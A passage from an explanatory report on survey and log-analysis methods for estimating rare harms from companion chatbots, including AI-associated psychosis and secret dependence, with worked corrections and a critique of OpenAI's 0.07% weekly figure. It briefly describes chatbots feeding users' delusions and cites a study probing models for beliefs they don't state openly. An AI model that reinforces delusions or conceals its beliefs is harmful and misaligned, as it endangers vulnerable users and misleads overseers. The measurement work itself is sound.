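| Heavy drug users, Curitiba | 76% |
| Women who had a therapeutic abortion, Iran | 60% |
| People who inject drugs, Iran | 54% |
| Women who had a miscarriage, Iran | 50% |
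| Sex workers, Iran | 45% |
| People who inject drugs, seven Georgian cities | 40.5% |
| Men who have sex with men, Tbilisi | 26% |
| Women who had an intentional abortion, Iran | 8% |

The three Iranian figures for lost or ended pregnancies range from 8% to 60%, even though they come from the same study of 222 women. Borrowing a figure from a loosely similar group could therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of seven. The harms linked with companion AI probably vary as widely. Many people may hear about a manic episode that ends in hospital, while nobody may hear about a secret dependence on a chatbot.

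Other ways of estimating visibility are weaker. Some researchers divide a scale-up estimate by one from another method and treat the result as visibility, which assumes that the other method is right. Others weight answers by how much respondents respect the group. In Chongqing, China, this gave a visibility of 111% for sex workers, which is impossible because a share of contacts cannot exceed 100%.

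In the game of contacts, participants have to guess what others know about them, and Feehan and Salganik cite psychological research showing that people tend to overestimate this. This would make the visibility estimate too high and the correction too small. The choice of participants also matters. For the Iranian study, reported in *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014) recruited sex workers and people who inject drugs at drop-in clinics. People who attend a clinic may be more open about their lives than those who stay away.

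Unlike a drug user, a man who thinks ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission cannot say how many of his friends know about his condition, because he does not know he is delusional. Researchers could interview people after they recover, but by then they may have told more friends. It might be better to ask about something definite, such as how many people knew at the time that the man had quit his job because of what the chatbot told him.

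### Heavy drug users in Curitiba

The same research group then used the game's results in a wider test. In *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS*, Salganik, Fazito and colleagues (2011) estimated the number of heavy drug users in Curitiba in five ways. They defined a heavy user as someone who had taken illegal drugs other than marijuana more than 25 times in the past six months.

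Two estimates came from asking people about their own drug use, in a government survey of about 1,000 residents in 2004 and the group's own survey of 500 adults in 2010. A third used records from a city treatment programme with 423 heavy users enrolled. Of the drug users interviewed for the study, 3.7% belonged to the programme, which implies a total of about 11,500 heavy users. The basic scale-up estimate used the number of heavy users the 500 adults said they knew, which was 3,075 among an estimated 92,003 acquaintances, or about six per respondent. The generalised estimate corrected the basic one for visibility and network size.

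| Method | Share of population | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own drug use, 2004 | 0.3% | 0–0.7% |
| Own drug use, 2010 | 0.6% | 0–1.6% |
| Treatment records | 0.6% | 0.3–3.2% |
| Basic scale-up | 3.3% | 2.7–4.1% |
| Generalised scale-up | 6.3% | 4.5–8.0% |

The estimates range from 4,700 to 114,000 heavy users. Correcting the scale-up estimate nearly doubled it, moving it further from the others. With visibility at 76%, a correction that large implies that heavy users knew about 70% as many people as other residents did.

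Salganik and colleagues had expected the three conventional estimates to be low, because people under-report their drug use and heavy users are hard to find at home. The treatment method also tends to miss richer users, who had less reason to attend a free public programme or give an interview for a small payment. But the gap between these estimates and the scale-up estimate was larger than they had expected, so they looked for reasons why the scale-up estimate might be too high.

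The possible explanation that worried them most was "drug use inflation", meaning that respondents may have counted people whose drug use fell well short of the definition. In an earlier Brazilian survey, almost half of respondents thought that someone who had ever used marijuana once or twice was at severe risk. Interviewers might also have shortened the long question to "How many people do you know that use drugs?" Dropping each of the nine interviewers in turn made little difference, but this check would not detect a shortcut they all took.

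The generalised estimate did not adjust for false reports. About nine in ten reports would have to be false to bring its 6.3% down to the 0.6% from the survey of people's own drug use. Alternatively, that survey could have missed nine in ten heavy users. Both errors could easily have contributed, and the data don't show how much each did.

Salganik and colleagues also estimated the sizes of 20 groups with known totals, such as city employees and women who had recently given birth. Most estimates were reasonable, although they tended to be too large for small groups and too small for large ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true size only 25% of the time, because they allowed for sampling error but not for errors in what people know and remember. The sampling interval around Alexander's estimate, from 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 6,600, also leaves out those errors.

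### Acquaintances or people one eats with

Researchers can also raise visibility by choosing which relationships to ask about. *Quantity Versus Quality* describes an experiment in a nationally representative 2011 survey in Rwanda. *The Network Survival Method for Estimating Adult Mortality*, which used the same survey to study deaths, gives the sample size as 4,669 people. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to report either on everyone they knew by the standard definition, which includes casual acquaintances, or only on people with whom they had shared a meal or drink.

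People share meals with fewer others than they know, so the second set of respondents supplied less information. Their answers still produced more accurate estimates of group sizes, presumably because people know more about those they eat with.

Asking about a smaller, closer group of acquaintances can reduce undercounting, but it also finds fewer cases. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people and a survey interviews 4,000. If each respondent has 300 acquaintances and knows about 40% of the cases among them, the survey will find about 48 cases and give an uncorrected rate of 1 in 25,000. If each respondent is instead asked about the 100 people they have shared meals with, and knows about 80% of the cases among them, the survey will find about 32 cases and give an uncorrected rate of 1 in 12,500. The standard error rises from 14% to 18% of the estimate, but the estimate rises from 40% to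 80% of the true rate.

The Rwandan researchers also estimated the sizes of four groups at risk of HIV. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones for Rwanda but lower than international benchmarks. Visibility remained a problem even with the better definition. Haghdoost and colleagues report that a pilot with 17 men who had sex with men estimated visibility at 20%, but the researchers considered the sample unrepresentative and did not use the figure. They instead showed results for every visibility level from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold range.

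### Correcting the estimate of 1 in 8,000

Correcting Alexander's survey requires three numbers that nobody has measured for AI-associated psychosis. Suppose visibility is 0.5, close to what HIV-positive people said about their relatives. Suppose also that affected people's networks are 0.7 times the normal size, close to the 0.69 that Maghsoudi and colleagues measured for Iranians who inject drugs. Both values are assumptions, and so is leaving out the frame ratio.

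Precision could be 0.91, since Alexander judged that 60 of the 66 descriptions he could classify involved psychosis or strange ideas. That value accepts the loosest case definition and takes every description at face value. The correction is then

(1 / 8,000) × 0.91 / (0.7 × 0.5) = about 1 in 3,100

If clinicians would confirm only three in ten reports, which is purely an assumption, the same calculation gives about 1 in 9,300. The table keeps relative network size at 0.7 and varies the other two inputs.

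| Visibility | Precision 0.91 | Precision 0.3 | Precision 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

The highest rate is about 30 times the lowest, and interviewing more people would not narrow the range. The uncorrected rate of 1 in 8,000 is right if precision equals visibility times relative network size. That product is 0.35 in the middle row.

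The three inputs also have to use the same case definition. Counting only people who needed hospital treatment would lower precision, because fewer of the reports would qualify, but it would probably raise visibility.

Alexander's phrase "your 100 closest friends" also conflicts with Feehan and Salganik's method, which requires that if one person counts another, the second also counts the first. A lonely man may count a former colleague among his closest friends while the colleague would not put him in the top 100. Asking affected people how many close friends they have would therefore overstate how many respondents had them in mind.

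### Isolation and publicity

Acquaintance counts undercount people with few contacts. This matters for companion AI because social withdrawal is one of the harms, and relatives often mentioned withdrawal in accounts sent to the Human Line Project.

Isolation can reduce relative network size far below the 0.7 in the example. Laga (2025), in *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method*, studied migrant domestic workers in Jordan, many of whom have little freedom of movement. In the governorate of Karak, these workers knew about 65 people on average, compared with 510 for the general population. That gives a relative network size of 0.13, so the basic estimate would be about an eighth of the true number even if every contact reported them. Someone absorbed in a chatbot is in a different position from a domestic worker confined to an employer's house, so this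 ratio may not apply to chatbot users.

Isolation affects the calculation differently depending on how the survey defines knowing someone. Under the usual definition, contact within the past two years, a woman who stopped answering messages in March still counts as an acquaintance of all her friends. Her network looks normal, but her visibility is low because her friends haven't seen what has happened to her. If the survey asks about meals shared in the past month, her network shrinks. The meal definition may therefore work less well for companion AI than it did in Rwanda.

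In principle, the generalised method can count people whom nobody would report, because they lower the average number of reports per affected person. Suppose there are 100 affected people, of whom 50 would each be reported by 20 people and the other 50 by nobody. Dividing the 1,000 reports by the average of 10 correctly gives 100. But if the researchers sample only people from the first group, the average is 20 and the estimate is 50. Chain recruitment, as in Curitiba, is likely to miss people in the second group because participants have to know someone who can recruit them.

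Publicity may instead raise the estimate. Once newspapers make "AI psychosis" a familiar phrase, people may apply it to a friend who merely talks about ChatGPT too much. Coverage could also help them recognise true cases. Suppose it raised visibility from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowered precision from 0.8 to 0.4. The number of reports per true case would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so a repeat survey would show the harm tripling even if its true frequency hadn't changed.

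### What a sound study would ask

A better study would start with a random sample of adults and count people as acquaintances only if they and the respondent know each other. It could randomly assign respondents to report on acquaintances or on people they had eaten with, as in Rwanda. *Using an Online Sample to Estimate the Size of an Offline Population* describes a variant that asked how many people respondents had shared food or drink with, or had spoken to, the day before. Most people can answer that directly, so researchers don't have to estimate network size from other questions. But one day's contacts would be too few for a harm this rare unless the sample were very large.

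The main question should describe what happened without labeling it, for example, "How many people do you know who, in the past 12 months, became convinced of something that alarmed their family, after long conversations with a chatbot?" This wording is clumsy, but it makes respondents less likely to apply a phrase from the news. Respondents who report a case should describe it, and some should be asked whether the person might agree to an interview.

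The study needs comparison groups to measure network size, but official statistics often define these groups differently than respondents do. Laga points out that Jordan's count of physicians employed by the health ministry includes vets and dentists, whom few respondents would think of as physicians. He tested an alternative, which is to ask respondents whether they belong to each group and estimate the group's size from their answers. Respondents then apply the same understanding of "physician" to themselves and to their acquaintances. In Jordan, the resulting estimates agreed well with census data, though less well for small groups.

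This method needs groups that are not too rare. With 500 respondents, there is a 36% chance that no respondent belongs to a group making up 0.2% of the population. Laga recommends groups that make up 1% to 2.5% of the population for a sample of that size. The groups should also carry little stigma, such as occupations.

Companion AI use would be a poor comparison group for that reason, but asking respondents about both their own use and their acquaintances' use would still help estimate how many of a user's contacts know about it. This matters because a friend who doesn't know about the chatbot is unlikely to connect it with a breakdown. If 27% of respondents said they used companion AI but their reports about acquaintances implied only 9%, about a third of users' contacts would seem to know, assuming that users have networks of normal size and answer honestly.

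Researchers should then check how well their model fits the answers. Ward, Smith and Zheng (2026), in *Bayesian Modeling for Aggregated Relational Data*, discuss treating groups of known size as unknown and checking whether the model recovers their sizes. Laga, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics*, recommend starting with a simple model and plotting what it fails to explain against respondents' characteristics. In data from 9,241 Ukrainians, the plots showed that the effects of age, gender, employment, internet access and secondary education differed between groups. Leaving out such characteristics can make cases appear to cluster when, for example, young respondents just know more young people.

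For companion AI, one of those characteristics should be how much the respondent has read about AI psychosis. If keen readers report three times as many cases as other people but don't report knowing more physicians, larger networks don't explain the difference. They may know more affected people, or they may apply the label more freely. Their descriptions of the cases would help to show which. No check of this kind can measure visibility, because a model can fit perfectly even if half the cases are hidden.

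To measure visibility, researchers need a second sample made up of people who have been through a chatbot-related crisis. The Human Line Project has almost 450 accounts, so researchers could probably find a few hundred people, about as many as played the game of contacts in Curitiba. Researchers should also recruit through hospitals and relatives, since people who have cut themselves off are unlikely to join a support group.

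## List experiments and other questions that hide the individual answer

People who know about a case may not report it, out of shame if it is their own or loyalty if it is a friend's. Some survey designs let them answer without revealing to anyone, including the interviewer, whether they know of a case. The researcher can still estimate the rate for the whole sample.

The most widely used of these designs is the list experiment, also called the item count technique. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults secretly confide in a chatbot. A random half of the sample sees four statements about the past year and reports how many are true, without indicating which:

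- I bought something second-hand.
- I went to a live sports event.
- I changed my mobile phone provider.
- I grew vegetables.

The other half sees the same four plus "I talked to a chatbot about my feelings and hid it from people close to me." The extra statement accounts for any difference between the average counts:

estimated prevalence = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

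If the averages are 1.92 and 1.80, about 12% of people secretly confided in a chatbot.

A list experiment assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that they count honestly. Both assumptions are most likely to fail at the ends of the scale. If all five statements are true of someone, answering "five" reveals the secret, so they may say "four" instead. Someone who secretly confides in a chatbot but has done none of the other things should answer "one". That could refer to any of the statements, but it may still feel risky if the other four are plainly unusual.

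Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, illustrate the method with a survey of Kenyans after the 2007 election. One group counted how many of four ordinary campaign experiences they had had, such as seeing posters in their area. A second group's list also included receiving money from a party or politician, and a third group's list instead included voting for someone because of such money. The published counts average 1.73, 1.93 and 1.96. Subtracting the first average from the other two gives estimates that about 20% had received money and 23% had voted because of it. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, since nobody can be swayed by money they never received, but each estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance easily explains the reversal. Twelve people in the second group answered "five", which revealed to the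 interviewer that they had received money.

A list hides the answer from other people but not from the respondent. It cannot help when people misreport to protect their own self-image, as Blair and colleagues point out. It also cannot help when people don't recognise their delusion, because they will leave it out of the count.

### The cost in precision

The four innocuous statements add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half of the sample contains n/2 people, the variance of each average is 2/n. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 4/n, so

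standard error = 2 / √n

A list experiment with 4,000 people has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.5 points takes 160,000 people. A direct question about a harm that affects 0.1% of people has a standard error of 0.05 points with 4,000 respondents. A list experiment would need 16 million respondents to match that.

Blair and colleagues report a smaller gap, with the list experiment's variance about 14 times that of a direct question. But they calculated this for a trait that half the population has, which is when a direct question is least precise. For a harm that affects 0.1% of people, the ratio is about 4,000.

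List experiments are noisier than direct questions, so with 1,000 respondents they will typically be more accurate only if people's reluctance to answer honestly shifts the direct estimate by more than 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000, the threshold is 3.9 points (corrected figures from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*). A harm that affects 0.1% of people can't be under-reported by more than 0.1 points. Even if everyone affected falsely answered "no" to the direct question, a list experiment would need about four million respondents to be more accurate.

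### Randomised response and the crosswise model

In randomised response, which dates from 1965, chance decides what each person's answer means. For example, the respondent rolls a die in private. On a one to four, they answer the sensitive question, and on a five or six they answer a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. Only the respondent knows which question the "yes" or "no" refers to. About 16% of people have mothers born in those months, so if 12% of the sample says yes,

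0.12 = (2/3 × true rate) + (1/3 × 0.16)

and the true rate is 10%.

Some people distrust the die and say no whatever it shows. The crosswise model avoids this by having no answer that looks innocent. Respondents consider both questions together and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the sensitive trait, 84 of those 100 will answer "different", because their mothers were born in other months. So will 144 of the other 900, whose mothers were born in January or February. The researcher sees 228 "different" answers and calculates

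true rate = (share answering "different" − birthday share) / (1 − 2 × birthday share)

which gives (0.228 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a question whose sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. The survey makes the question inaccurate on purpose and then corrects for it, so everything depends on knowing exactly how inaccurate it is.

Another design, the person count technique, hides the respondent's answer in a count of people instead of a count of statements. *Asking Sensitive Questions*, a 2019 presentation by Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, gives an example in which respondents think of three people they know and say how many of the four, including themselves, have ever taken cocaine. A comparison group counts only the three acquaintances. A rare harm produces little noise in this design because almost everyone answers zero. Privacy is weaker, though, because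 someone who answers "one" to a question about chatbot-related psychosis reveals that it happened either to them or to one of three acquaintances.

The table compares the designs for a harm that affects 0.1% of people, assuming that everyone follows the instructions and answers truthfully.

| Design | Standard error with 4,000 people | People needed for a standard error of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
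| Direct question | 0.05 points | 4,000 |
| Person count | 0.19 points | 56,000 |
| Crosswise model | 0.85 points | 1.2 million |
| List experiment | 3.2 points | 16 million |

With 4,000 people, all three indirect designs have a standard error larger than the 0.1% they are trying to measure.

### How much people hide

For more common behaviour, the case for these methods depends on how much people hide when asked directly. Researchers usually measure this by comparing an indirect design with a direct question about the same thing. Blair and colleagues collected 264 such comparisons from list experiments conducted up to 2017. On topics people were expected to under-report, list experiments gave rates 3.5 percentage points higher on average than direct questions. The gap was 8.4 points for vote buying and almost zero for religious prejudice. The largest average gap was in the other direction.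 People asked directly overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points, probably more from fear of the state than from embarrassment.

Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, combined 303 estimates from 89 articles and also found that lists outperformed direct questions on average. Their 2019 presentation put the average advantage at 8.5 points, and *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019) put it at 8.9. The 8.5-point average includes things people overstate, such as voting, which had larger gaps in Blair and colleagues' data. For something shameful, 3.5 points may therefore be a better guide. Results also vary widely. In Junkermann and colleagues' analysis, the expected range for a new study ran from 11 points in the wrong direction to 28 points in the right one.

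Small average gaps don't prove that people are honest. Blair and colleagues caution that list experiments are too noisy to detect moderate bias, and that their results mainly rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most topics. They also cite research in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their use. If 2% of a population uses a drug and half of them deny it, the gap is only one point, but the survey misses half the users.

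Blair and colleagues also offer a way to judge how much people are likely to hide. For respondents to have a reason to hide an answer, they must have someone in mind who might learn it, believe that this person could work it out, think that the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer in some way for giving another. A woman answering questions about her chatbot boyfriend while her husband sits beside her meets all four conditions. If she fills in an anonymous form on her phone during a lunch break, she may meet none, in which case a direct question will do.

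### False positives

These comparisons all treat the higher rate of an undesirable behaviour as the more accurate one. That is reasonable if people misreport only by denying the behaviour, but complicated instructions can also lead people to admit to behaviour they haven't engaged in.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model, a question format that hides individual answers, by asking about things that almost nobody in the sample could have experienced. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model estimated rates of 8% and 5%.

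The same survey found 12 points more excessive drinking with the crosswise model than with a direct question. False positives could account for much of this difference, which earlier researchers would have taken as evidence of more honest answers. In another test, Höglinger and Diekmann compared answers about a school-leaving certificate with what the same people had said earlier. Seven per cent of those without the trait were counted as having it, but the overall rate was close to correct because false negatives offset these false positives. Checking only the overall rate would have missed the errors, as it did with the parents' reports of theft.

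Random answers are one cause of overestimates. Half of the people who click at random will choose "different", and the crosswise formula turns an even split into an estimated rate of 50%. If 1% of respondents click at random, the estimated rate of a rare harm therefore rises by about half a percentage point. For a harm that affects 0.1% of people, 0.2% of respondents clicking at random would double the estimate.

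In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test in 2019 with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, adding dengue fever and a list experiment. The crosswise estimates ranged from 5.2% to 14.7% for these conditions, whose true prevalence is near zero. In the Swiss panel, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, but under 5% admitted to answering any of the three questions at random. Excluding those who admitted this hardly changed the results.

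The harmless questions were also less reliable than expected. About 84.5% of house numbers start with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of the Swiss respondents said that their mother's did when asked directly. If people answered the same way within the crosswise model, that error alone would produce an estimate of 28% for a disease nobody had. When Wolter and Diekmann replaced the theoretical shares with the measured ones, the false positives fell sharply, and in the student survey they were no longer distinguishable from zero.

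*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) reports that, across 141 items, crosswise estimates average 4.88 percentage points higher than estimates from direct questions. For a rare trait, 10% of respondents clicking at random would produce a gap of that size even if nobody answered more honestly.

List experiments are vulnerable to the same error. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so every 1% of respondents who do this again adds half a percentage point to the estimate. Wolter and Diekmann describe a list experiment in Singapore which estimated that 12% of people had been invited to dinner with the prime minister. They also describe a study that compared the results of list experiments about voting with official turnout records in New Zealand and London. The list did not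 make non-voters more honest, and it made more genuine voters appear not to have voted. This brought the estimate for both groups together closer to the official turnout, so a researcher making the usual comparison would have judged the list a success.

Wolter and Diekmann's own results for lists were better. Five of their six estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and so was the average. The exception was a rate of 9.6% for donated organs in the Swiss panel, perhaps because some people thought the question was about being willing to donate. But with around 1,500 to 1,800 people split between the two lists in each survey, a single estimate has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points. The other five results show that lists don't always produce large false positives, but the surveys were too small to detect an error of two or three points. Direct questions also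 produced some false positives, at 1.8% to 3% in the Swiss panel.

### Improving the list

Defenders of list experiments propose ways to reduce both noise and miscounting. In a double list experiment, everyone sees two lists with different innocuous statements. Half of the sample sees the sensitive statement on one list, and the other half sees it on the other, so everyone answers it once. Blair and colleagues report that this cuts the variance by about 50%. Choosing the innocuous statements well can cut it by 40% to 55%. The best lists mix common and rare experiences, and include some that rarely go together, so that most people have similar counts and few reach the top or bottom. In *Response Error in a List Experiment*, Rinken and colleagues repeat earlier advice that the innocuous statements should not themselves be embarrassing.

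Researchers can also ask the sensitive question directly and use the list only to estimate how many of the people who said no should have said yes. This has reduced the variance by 12% to 50%. If all three reductions reached their maximum and could be multiplied together, the standard error with 4,000 people would fall from 3.2 percentage points to about 1.1. That would meaningfully improve estimates of secret companion use, but for a harm affecting 0.1% of people, the standard error would still be over ten times the rate.

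Junkermann and colleagues found that double lists seemed to do worse than ordinary ones. But the researchers judged a list by how far it moved the answer in the expected direction, so the double lists may have scored lower simply because they produced fewer false positives.

A statistical test can check whether the counts imply a negative number of people in some category, which would show that the extra statement had changed the other answers. Of the 166 list experiments with enough data, 160 passed. This is encouraging, although Blair and colleagues suspect that failed experiments often go unpublished. The test can also miss random answers, because they need not imply a negative number. To guard against random answers, a researcher can add to the short list a fifth statement that is true of nobody. Both lists are then the same length, so random answers no longer produce a difference between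 them.

### List experiments about AI

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on delusions, suicidal crises or dependence linked to chatbots. The list experiments on people's use of AI are mostly about cheating.

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports that 9.6% of Vietnamese undergraduates admitted to cheating when asked directly, while a list experiment estimated 23.7%, according to a passage quoted in The Cheat Sheet's *Research*. If the direct answers were accurate, about a third of the students would have had to answer the list at random to produce that gap. Careless counting should also have inflated the list estimate of how many students intended to cheat, but that estimate was similar to the direct one. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to students hiding that they had cheated. *How vulnerable are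 UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton) estimates from a modified list experiment that 22% of the students surveyed in the UK had cheated in 2023/24.

In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed Prolific members for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) about the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." They asked 504 people directly and another 1,996 through a double list. With typical lists, a design of this size has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points for the list estimate and 2 for the direct estimate, so the two would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The statement also covers any past use, including use that a study allowed.

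*Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to AI models to look for beliefs the models don't state openly. Researchers can give a model the same list thousands of times, so precision is much less of a problem than with people.

### Secret companion use

List experiments work best for behaviour that is fairly common and that many people hide. Secret AI use may well qualify. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users (62%) said they had concealed their use of AI from someone. Respondents' main task was to describe such an episode, so people who had concealed their use may have been more likely to take part.

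Concealment also distorts rates of harm per user. If 27% of adults admit to using companion AI, as in the Elon survey, but the true share is 40%, the true rates are about a third lower than they appear. A double list with 4,000 people would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, small enough to detect that 13-point gap. It would be too imprecise for romantic chat, which about 2.4% of internet-using adults reported in that survey. Even if the true rate were twice as high, the gap would be roughly one standard error.

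Comparing groups is even harder. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if their rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. A survey could therefore show that people under-report companion use but not whether men hide it more than women.

If people worry that a spouse or interviewer will learn their answers, a researcher can instead let them answer privately, for example through a questionnaire on their own phone or recorded questions played through headphones. This adds no noise, but whoever holds the data may still be able to identify respondents.

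### Protecting answers about acquaintances

Asking about other people can also make it easier to answer honestly. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* describes a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60% said they used AI tools but 90% thought the average student did. Students may have under-reported their own use or overestimated everyone else's, and we can't tell which from the two percentages. Students asked about "the average student" also give an impression rather than a count, as they would in scale-up.

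Respondents may still hesitate to mention those people. A Chinese study described by Laga and colleagues found that people interviewed at home were reluctant to admit knowing sex workers. The researchers combined scale-up with randomised response, so that only the respondent knew whether an answer was about sex workers or something unrelated. People became much more willing to answer truthfully. This method estimates only the average number of sex workers known across the sample, so it works with the basic scale-up estimator but not with more elaborate models that need each respondent's answer.

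For a rare harm, the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the unrelated question. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people and respondents know 300 people each, the average respondent knows 0.03 cases, and an ordinary scale-up survey of 4,000 people has a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. If a coin flip instead decides whether each person reports on that harm or on people called Michael, of whom they know about two, the number of Michaels varies so much more than the number of cases that the standard error becomes larger than the estimate. If the unrelated question is about a harmless event that is equally rare, and its average is known from elsewhere, the standard error is only about 18% of the estimate. An answer of "one" is then as likely to refer to the harmless event as to the harm.

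That is reasonable protection for a sister who doesn't want to expose her brother, and 4,000 interviews would be enough, though the estimate would still need correcting for hidden cases and false reports.

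## Counting harms from chat logs

Chatbot companies already have what their users typed, so they don't need to question anyone. They can analyse millions of conversations in a week, including those of people who would hide a problem from an interviewer or don't know they have one.

An analysis usually starts with a sample of conversations and a written definition of the harm. An AI model reads each conversation and flags those that fit the definition, and people check some of its decisions. To report a rate per user, the company also has to link the flagged conversations to accounts. Errors can enter at every step, and errors in linking conversations to accounts are easy to overlook.

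### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, then estimated how many of each week's active users showed each kind of sign. The head counts in the table assume 800 million weekly users, the number chief executive Sam Altman announced that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

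| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the message figure uses a broader definition than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users also belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Depending on the overlap, the total is between 0.15% and 0.37% of users, or 1.2 to 3 million people.

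OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improved. It did not claim that the flagged users were ill or that ChatGPT had harmed them. The company pointed out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with this many users will have some in crisis.

OpenAI's later updates added safeguards but no new rates. In February, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million. If the rate were still 0.07%, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI had a new default model by May, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), and there is no particular reason to expect the rate to have stayed the same.

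### What 0.07% could mean

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". Recall is another name for sensitivity. The company gave no figure for recall or precision. Anyone who had both could calculate the true rate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the missed cases.

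If the classifier's recall is 80% and every flagged user is a true case, the true rate is 0.07% / 0.8, or about 0.09%, which is 700,000 people. But the classifier could flag the same 0.07% of users if the true rate were only 0.01%, or 80,000 people. It would then correctly flag 0.008% of users and wrongly flag another 0.062%, so about one flagged user in nine would be a true case. For this to happen, it would need to wrongly flag just one in 1,600 unaffected users.

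Both scenarios give exactly the published figure. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't be used to tell them apart, because it requires the missing error rates. The true rate could also be higher than 0.09%. If the classifier had no false positives but detected only a fifth of affected users, the true rate would be 0.35%.

OpenAI did report one measure of agreement, but it concerns ChatGPT's replies, not the classifier's accuracy. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Clinicians could agree that a reply was kind and sensible without knowing whether the user was psychotic. The company also advertised a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short of its standards, but this doesn't mean that fewer users were in trouble.

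Precision would be fairly easy to measure. Clinicians could estimate it to within about three percentage points by reading the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users. Recall is much harder to measure. With a true rate of 0.09% and a recall of 80%, about one unflagged user in 5,700 is a missed case, so clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 570,000 unflagged users to find 100 missed cases. A company could reduce the work by concentrating on users whose scores fell just below the threshold and taking a smaller random sample of the rest, but its staff would still be reading the private conversations of a great many people who are fine.

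OpenAI already has people who read flagged conversations. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can notify a friend or relative chosen by the user after both automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A backlog is a serious problem for someone in danger, but it matters less for estimating precision, which needs only a random sample of flagged conversations. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations cannot estimate recall, however large the team.

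Outsiders can test detection by writing conversations themselves. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers' parent organisation, Common Sense Media, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any notifications.

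The test is weak evidence about the 0.07%, because a company may reasonably require more certainty to alert a parent than to include a user in a count. But a similar test couldSmeasure recall roughly without anyone reading a real user's messages. Clinicians would write a few thousand varied scripts, and the company would run them through the classifier that produces the published rates. The result would be rough because actors playing people with delusions may be easier to detect than people who have them.

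### From messages to people

A tiny error rate per message can add up to a large one per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and the company counts a user as affected after a single flag. Someone who sends 62 messages in a week has about a 0.062% chance of being wrongly counted, which equals the false-positive rate in the pessimistic scenario above. Someone who sends 2,000 has about a 2% chance. Heavy users would therefore appear more prone to psychosis even if they weren't. OpenAI did not say how many flagged messages it requires before counting a user as affected.

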